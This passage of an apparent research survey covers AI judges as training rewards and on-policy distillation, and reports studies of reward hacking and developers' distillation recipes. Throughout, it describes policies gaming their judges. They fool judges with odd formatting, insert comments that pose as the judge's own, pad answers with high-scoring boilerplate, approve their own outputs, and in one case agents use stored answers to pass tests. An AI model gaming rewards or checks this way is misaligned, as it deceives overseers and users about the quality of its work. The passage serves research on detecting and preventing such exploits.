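| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

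The policies became more convincing but no more accurate. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When the reward was for correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judge. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with this reward.

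These accuracy figures come from greedy decoding. When Wang sampled answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter judge rose by 23 points after 50 steps, but its greedy accuracy hardly changed. The gain came from sharpening, which a developer could easily mistake for learning.

Two combinations of judge and policy contradict the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so its rate of accepting wrong answers should have risen no faster. But that rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

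Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less badly, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Wang stresses that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy. The damage also depended on the judge's model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, all paired with the same small policy, the damage was mildest with Qwen and worst with OLMo.

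### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first from how often the starting policy produces a given type of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it, both measured before training. The product of these two rates and the number of responses per training step is the flaw's *exposure*, the expected number of times per step that the policy earns a reward for it.

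Suppose a training step has 256 responses. If 2% of them show flaw A and the judge accepts 60% of those, flaw A's exposure is 3.1. If 1% show flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of those, flaw B's exposure is 2.3. The policy will probably exploit A first, although an audit of the judge alone would rank B as more serious.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of empty or meaningless answer that some judges accept. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems, and seven judges compared its answers with reference answers. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original policy were of the 14 types, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce each type at a chosen rate. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in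 six runs, and the policy's own rate did so in two.

One of the judges was a fine-tuned version of another. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted some of the meaningless answers far more often than the original did.

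Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because of how GRPO normalises rewards. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses to a problem, that response gets a normalised reward of +2.47. If it accepts six, each gets only +0.54. On a hard problem, a meaningless answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded response, so the update strongly reinforces it.

The method predicts the first flaw that the policy exploits, but in several runs the policy later switched to one that the judge accepted more often. Without the extra fine-tuning, the original policy exploited no flaws within 300 steps, so these results do not show how often such flaws would appear in ordinary training.

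### How a judge's doubts spread to the policy

Judges also reject correct answers, and a policy can learn from these errors too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain, so they made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the starting policy's answers.

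The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy answered correctly. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers without rating them as wrong, because the strict setting required a probability above 98%. For example, it gave Rome a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic. On questions outside the training set, the trained policy refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

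To confirm the cause, they set the twelve verdicts by hand and left everything else unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the policy refused 5% of former capitals when the verdicts were favourable and 90% when they were not. The policies also refused former capitals that their own judges would have accepted. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of them.

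When a judge rewarded a wrong answer about a single fact, the policy memorised it for that question, but its answers to new questions barely changed. Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions.

Yue and Vance also took a majority vote of five judges at the same strictness, but voting did not correct the error because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two policies gave wrong answers for 85% and 95% of the capitals they had previously got right.

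A grader with no outside knowledge worked better. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, training rewarded that answer, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, this method did about as well as training with the answer key, and the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the former capitals. The method worked less well when the starting policy was overconfident, so a developer still needs some labelled questions to set the threshold.

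An ordinary evaluation would miss the lost category, because the judge-trained policies abstained about as often overall as policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The KL penalty used in all the main runs didn't prevent the category from being lost. The experiments cover only short factual answers, so the effect on essays or advice is unknown.

### Loops without a fixed judge or policy

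Reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the changes that an AI judge scores higher. In a document-review task, the rewritten instructions told the model to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding problems.

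Wahi also used such a loop to improve a judge of code quality. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge's scores matched those of human engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, they matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time, which implies a match on about 16 of the 39 new directories, or 41%. The engineers had scored only the original 15, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. Some of the drop may come from errors in those labels rather than in the judge.

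In other systems, the policy is its own judge, and each update changes both. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a policy checked its own responses against a list of yes-or-no requirements. It learned to raise its reward by answering yes more often instead of following instructions better. Its accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. A frozen judge rules out this failure, since the policy can change only its responses. Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the policy on labelled verdicts and penalising it for approving every response.

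### Which remedies help?

A KL penalty is the most common safeguard, but the evidence on it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights with their largest direct judge, and the gold score collapsed with all four.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the KL penalty with a different approach. They maximise

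$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the policy's average reward, $\phi$ stands for its parameters and $\gamma$ is a weight. The second term penalises steep slopes, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the parameters would greatly change the reward. The idea is that exploits often sit on such peaks. For example, a judge might give a high score to a wrong answer with one peculiar format but not to similar answers. In their experiments, the slope did become steeper when reward hacking began.

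One study trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge could see the correct answer, but a policy trained without any safeguard still learned to fool it with odd formatting. The table compares the remedies with a better judge and with debate training. All figures are mathematical accuracy, but only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Remedy | Policy | Without remedy | With remedy | Trained on correct answers |
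|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 52.1% |
| Gradient regularisation (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5B | 20.7% | 41.0% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty (Ackermann and colleagues) | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 72.9% |
| Gradient regularisation (Ackermann and colleagues) | 1.5B | 1.9% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| 7B judge instead of 1.5B (Wang) | 1.5B | 43% | 61% | 65% |
| Debate, peak accuracy (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | 72.6% | 74.7% | 77.3% |

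The KL penalty's large effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy may still be a form of early stopping. If the penalty stops the policy short of the collapse, final accuracy will be much higher even if peak accuracy is not. Gradient regularisation did better in both cases, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could fail if a judge's errors form a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak. A general preference, such as one for familiar wording, could plausibly produce such a plateau.

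In the debate experiment, a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged solutions from a stronger policy. Without debate, the policy learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

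With debate, the same policy also plays a critic that argues against each solution before the judge votes on it eight times. If six votes accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

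Debate gives the critic, as well as the solver, a chance to mislead the judge. In early tests without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver's replies became more aggressive. Debate did not help when the critic was fixed instead of trained alongside the solver.

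Changing how a single judge gives its verdict had mixed results. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to compare, the policy exploited the judge even faster. Dash and colleagues raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points by using a separate judge that checked each requirement in turn. As with repeated AI labels, averaging over more requirements reduces random errors but not a judge's consistent leniency.

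Developers can also add a test case that no honest system could pass, as Wahi recommends, so that a pass warns them of possible cheating. In one set of 47 contract tests, agents found answers stored on the computer and passed every test, including one whose reference answer made no sense. Without access to those answers, they passed 68.1%.

### Do these results apply to plain likelihood rewards?

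The results apply most directly to rewards based on the probability of a verdict. Liu and colleagues, Wang and Yue, and Vance all computed their rewards or acceptance decisions from such probabilities, and none of these designs was safe from a judge's errors.

None of the experiments in this section rewarded a policy for the plain log-probability of its response. With that reward, no judge evaluates the response, so flattering comments or invented rules would help only if they made the text more predictable. The likely exploits are repetition, padding and stock phrases. Rewards based on a user's likely follow-up remark fall between plain log-probability and an AI judge's verdict, because a response that claims the user is already satisfied might make approving remarks more likely.

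Exposure should also matter for likelihood rewards, because it depends on how reinforcement learning works and not on the kind of judge. In the distillation run that collapsed into loops, 4.2% of the starting student's test responses were severely repetitive, and the teacher scored such text highly. At that rate, a training step with 256 responses would contain about 11 of them. Measuring how often the starting policy writes high-scoring bad text could therefore give a warning before training with a likelihood reward too. The finding that preferences about form spread to new questions is also relevant, since predictability depends largely on form.

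Gao and colleagues' curves are less likely to apply to a likelihood scorer. Their reward models were trained on the gold standard's labels, so the gold score rose before it fell. A likelihood scorer is not trained this way, and plain log-probability was only slightly better than chance at picking the better of two responses. The gold score might therefore hardly rise before it falls.

Earlier experiments come close to a direct test. Several studies of on-policy distillation tracked the student's accuracy in mathematics, and the film-review experiment used a separate classifier as its gold standard. But the rewards in both cases subtract a second model's log-probability, which changes what the policy learns. A direct test would reward only the scorer's mean log-probability, vary the KL penalty and have people rate the policy's responses throughout training. An AI judge would be a poor gold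 standard because, like the scorer, it might give higher scores to predictable text.

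## What developers report from large-scale training

In developers' technical reports for their models, a likelihood reward nearly always means on-policy distillation, which weights each token of the student's text by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers have adopted it. Each recipe produced a finished model, which is good evidence that the method can work at scale. The reports are weaker evidence about why it works, because developers usually change several things at once and have little reason to describe failed runs.

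### Large teachers for small students

Alibaba's Qwen team used distillation to avoid repeating a long training process for every model size. The largest models went through four training stages, two of which used reinforcement learning, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, first trained on text written by larger models. They then wrote their own responses, with a Qwen3 model of 32 or 235 billion parameters as the teacher.

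After the first of these phases, a small model solved 55.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gap is about two problems and could be due to chance, but the difference in GPU hours is too large for that. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. The Qwen team needed its large models anyway, but a developer without a suitable teacher would have to pay for one. The team later used the same two phases for small vision-language models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

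Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, reproduces the result with less compute. The lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning examples, which brought it to 60% on the same AIME problems, and then raised it to 70% with about 150 steps of distillation. It estimates that the distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70% with more supervised examples would have. The higher figure includes the compute needed to generate the teacher-written examples, and the lower one leaves it out. The lab did not run the supervised alternative, but extrapolated from its earlier results that about two million examples would be enough. The estimate also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the lab used an 8-billion-parameter one because it worked slightly better.

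A second experiment gave an even larger saving in compute, of 50 to 100 times. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model, which caught up in under 10 steps. The saving applies only to copying what the first model learned and doesn't count the compute for the original 70 steps.

In another test, the student trained on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 responses per step, and roughly matched its teacher on the AIME. One problem can hardly teach all the mathematics the contest requires, so the training probably made existing abilities easier to use, as Cui and colleagues concluded from their own small models. The Qwen team reports that distillation also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' conclusion, because the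 lead they measured disappeared only at 256 attempts.

### Many specialists, one student

In 2026, several developers began to use distillation to address a different problem, which is that training one model on many subjects at once often improves one skill at the expense of another. To build a 309-billion-parameter model, Xiaomi first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly with reinforcement learning (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). The student then answered prompts from every field, and the specialist in each prompt's field scored the student's tokens.

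| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

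The student roughly matched its teachers in mathematics and programming. In web research it closed less than a third of the gap, and its creative writing got worse. By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary outcome reward to the distillation weights, so the table may not show the effect of distillation alone.

*GLM-5* (2026) uses distillation to recover skills that can erode over successive stages of reinforcement learning. In the final stage of training, its developers used the models saved at the end of the earlier stages as teachers, each for prompts from its own training set. The teacher's scores replace the usual comparison within a group of responses, so training no longer needs many responses per prompt.

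Thinking Machines Lab reports a similar repair. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the IFEval score to 83%. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose during distillation, from 36% to 41%, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to the documents.

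The largest documented case is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek entirely replaced its predecessor's stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with distillation from more than ten specialists. The specialists were still trained with reinforcement learning, and distillation was used only to combine their skills. The tenfold saving in the Qwen3 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much total compute a recipe like this one needs.

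DeepSeek-V4's benchmark scores can't be used to isolate the contribution of distillation either, because the model also has a new architecture and more training data. Before any of this fine-tuning, the larger base model scored 55.2 on a test of factual recall, compared with 28.3 for its predecessor's base model.

Moonshot AI used nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialist teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that 35% of prompts went to a teacher for agent tasks, 25% to one for reasoning, 20% to one trained on human feedback and 15% to one for using tools with images. The other 5% went to the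 student's own starting version, which discourages unnecessary change. NVIDIA stopped this stage after 30 steps, then ran a second one for chat and vision, which had improved more slowly. The Lightning model had no distillation stage of this kind.

| Model | Teachers | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 models | A larger Qwen3 model | After supervised training on teachers' text |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists and the student itself | After specialist training |
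| GLM-5 | Its own earlier versions | Final stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | In place of mixed reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 | Nine specialists | After specialist reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Four specialists and the student's starting version | After general reinforcement learning |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | After specialist reinforcement learning |
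| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | After specialist training |

### How distillation compares with the alternatives

Xiaomi researchers also ran one of the few controlled comparisons. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) started every method from the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software repair. The last column shows what share of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three fields.

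| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 86% |
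| Supervised training on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field at a time | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 78% |

Distillation came first overall, but mixed reinforcement learning did better on two of the five benchmarks. More than half of distillation's lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the difference is eight tasks out of 500. Its advantage in training samples was clearer. Distillation came close to the specialists after about 25,000 samples for following instructions and 30,000 for software repair, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. Distillation's totals exclude the samples used to train the specialists.

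Other results narrow distillation's lead further. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned supervised training on teachers' text matched multi-teacher distillation, and merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. In the *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), on-policy distillation scored 65.7% on a set of geometry problems and supervised training scored 65.4%. The Pistis developers used distillation for their 9-billion-parameter models but only reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter ones. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the combined model's parameters directly, layer by layer, from a few hundred of the specialists' answers. This works only for specialists that share a base model. The combined model was more accurate on average than either specialist, which suggests that part of what distillation achieves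 in production may not need training.

Distillation doesn't combine skills evenly, either. *Open-MOPD* (2026) sent every prompt to the right specialist, but its 3-billion-parameter student still fell short of its teachers, by much more in some fields than in others. One cause is that many programs average the training loss over tokens. If mathematics responses have 9,500 tokens and chat responses have 500, mathematics gets 95% of the weight when both have the same number of prompts. This can't explain why MiMo-V2-Flash got worse at creative writing, since Xiaomi's formula divides each response's loss by its length.

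### Safeguards

Developers also report the failures seen in small experiments, mostly to explain why they took a precaution. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), an open recipe for a 9-billion-parameter model, masks responses that reach the length limit because a teacher's scores on cut-off text would push the student towards text that no finished answer contains. Cui and colleagues also masked such responses. The recipe also ignores any token whose loss exceeds a fixed limit.

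Ma and colleagues instead cap the size of the weights. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the student and one in a billion under the teacher, its weight is −20, and a cap of 5 would change that to −5. Xiaomi's MiMo recipe drops tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between its text-generating software and its training software. The Pistis developers replaced reverse KL with a measure that has an upper limit and found training more stable, which fits Piskorz and colleagues' prediction that reverse KL would be unstable.

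Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek says scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so it compares the two models over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Because storing that many numbers for every position would be impractical, DeepSeek stores the teacher's last hidden representation, which has 7,168 numbers in a model the size of its largest, and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the alternative tokens may matter more when many specialists teach one student. But Motif 3's developers had seven specialists and software that could compare whole distributions, and still scored only the student's token. Li and colleagues also found little difference in a small experiment whose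 teacher came from the same model as the student.

Ma and colleagues start the student from the same model that the specialists started from, and this common origin may be the most important safeguard. Teacher and student were also this closely related in Cui and colleagues' successful run, but not in the one that collapsed.

Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a low KL divergence always means that the teacher assigns the student's behaviour a high probability. The claim holds once the student matches the teacher completely, but it can fail before then. Cui and colleagues' student got stuck repeating text, and the teacher also gave that text a high probability. The lab's students had either a supervised warm-up or a teacher trained from the same base model, so they may rarely have produced such text.

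One of the lab's examples shows a milder form of the problem. A student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that led to the mistake but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

### AI judges in production

Large developers also use AI judges as rewards, usually alongside other checks. The Qwen team used fixed rules where possible for general reinforcement learning. For responses the rules couldn't score, it had an older 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compare them with a reference answer. Where there was no reference, the team used a reward model trained on human preferences. The team credits well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking. Xiaomi had an AI judge rate helpfulness and safety against detailed criteria and reference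 answers.

DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations. Training the judge may keep the policy from simply approving its own responses, as it partly did for Dash and colleagues, but confirming this would require a gold standard not used in training.

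Few public accounts describe a commercial system going wrong because of an AI judge. In one, Wahi's document-review system learned to open every explanation with terms that scored well. A specialist model with a similar fault could pass it on through distillation. The Solar Open 2 developers leave out the correctness reward during distillation because, they argue, each specialist's probabilities already reflect the reward it was trained on. By the same reasoning, those probabilities also reflect that reward's errors, which the student would learn along with the specialist's skill.
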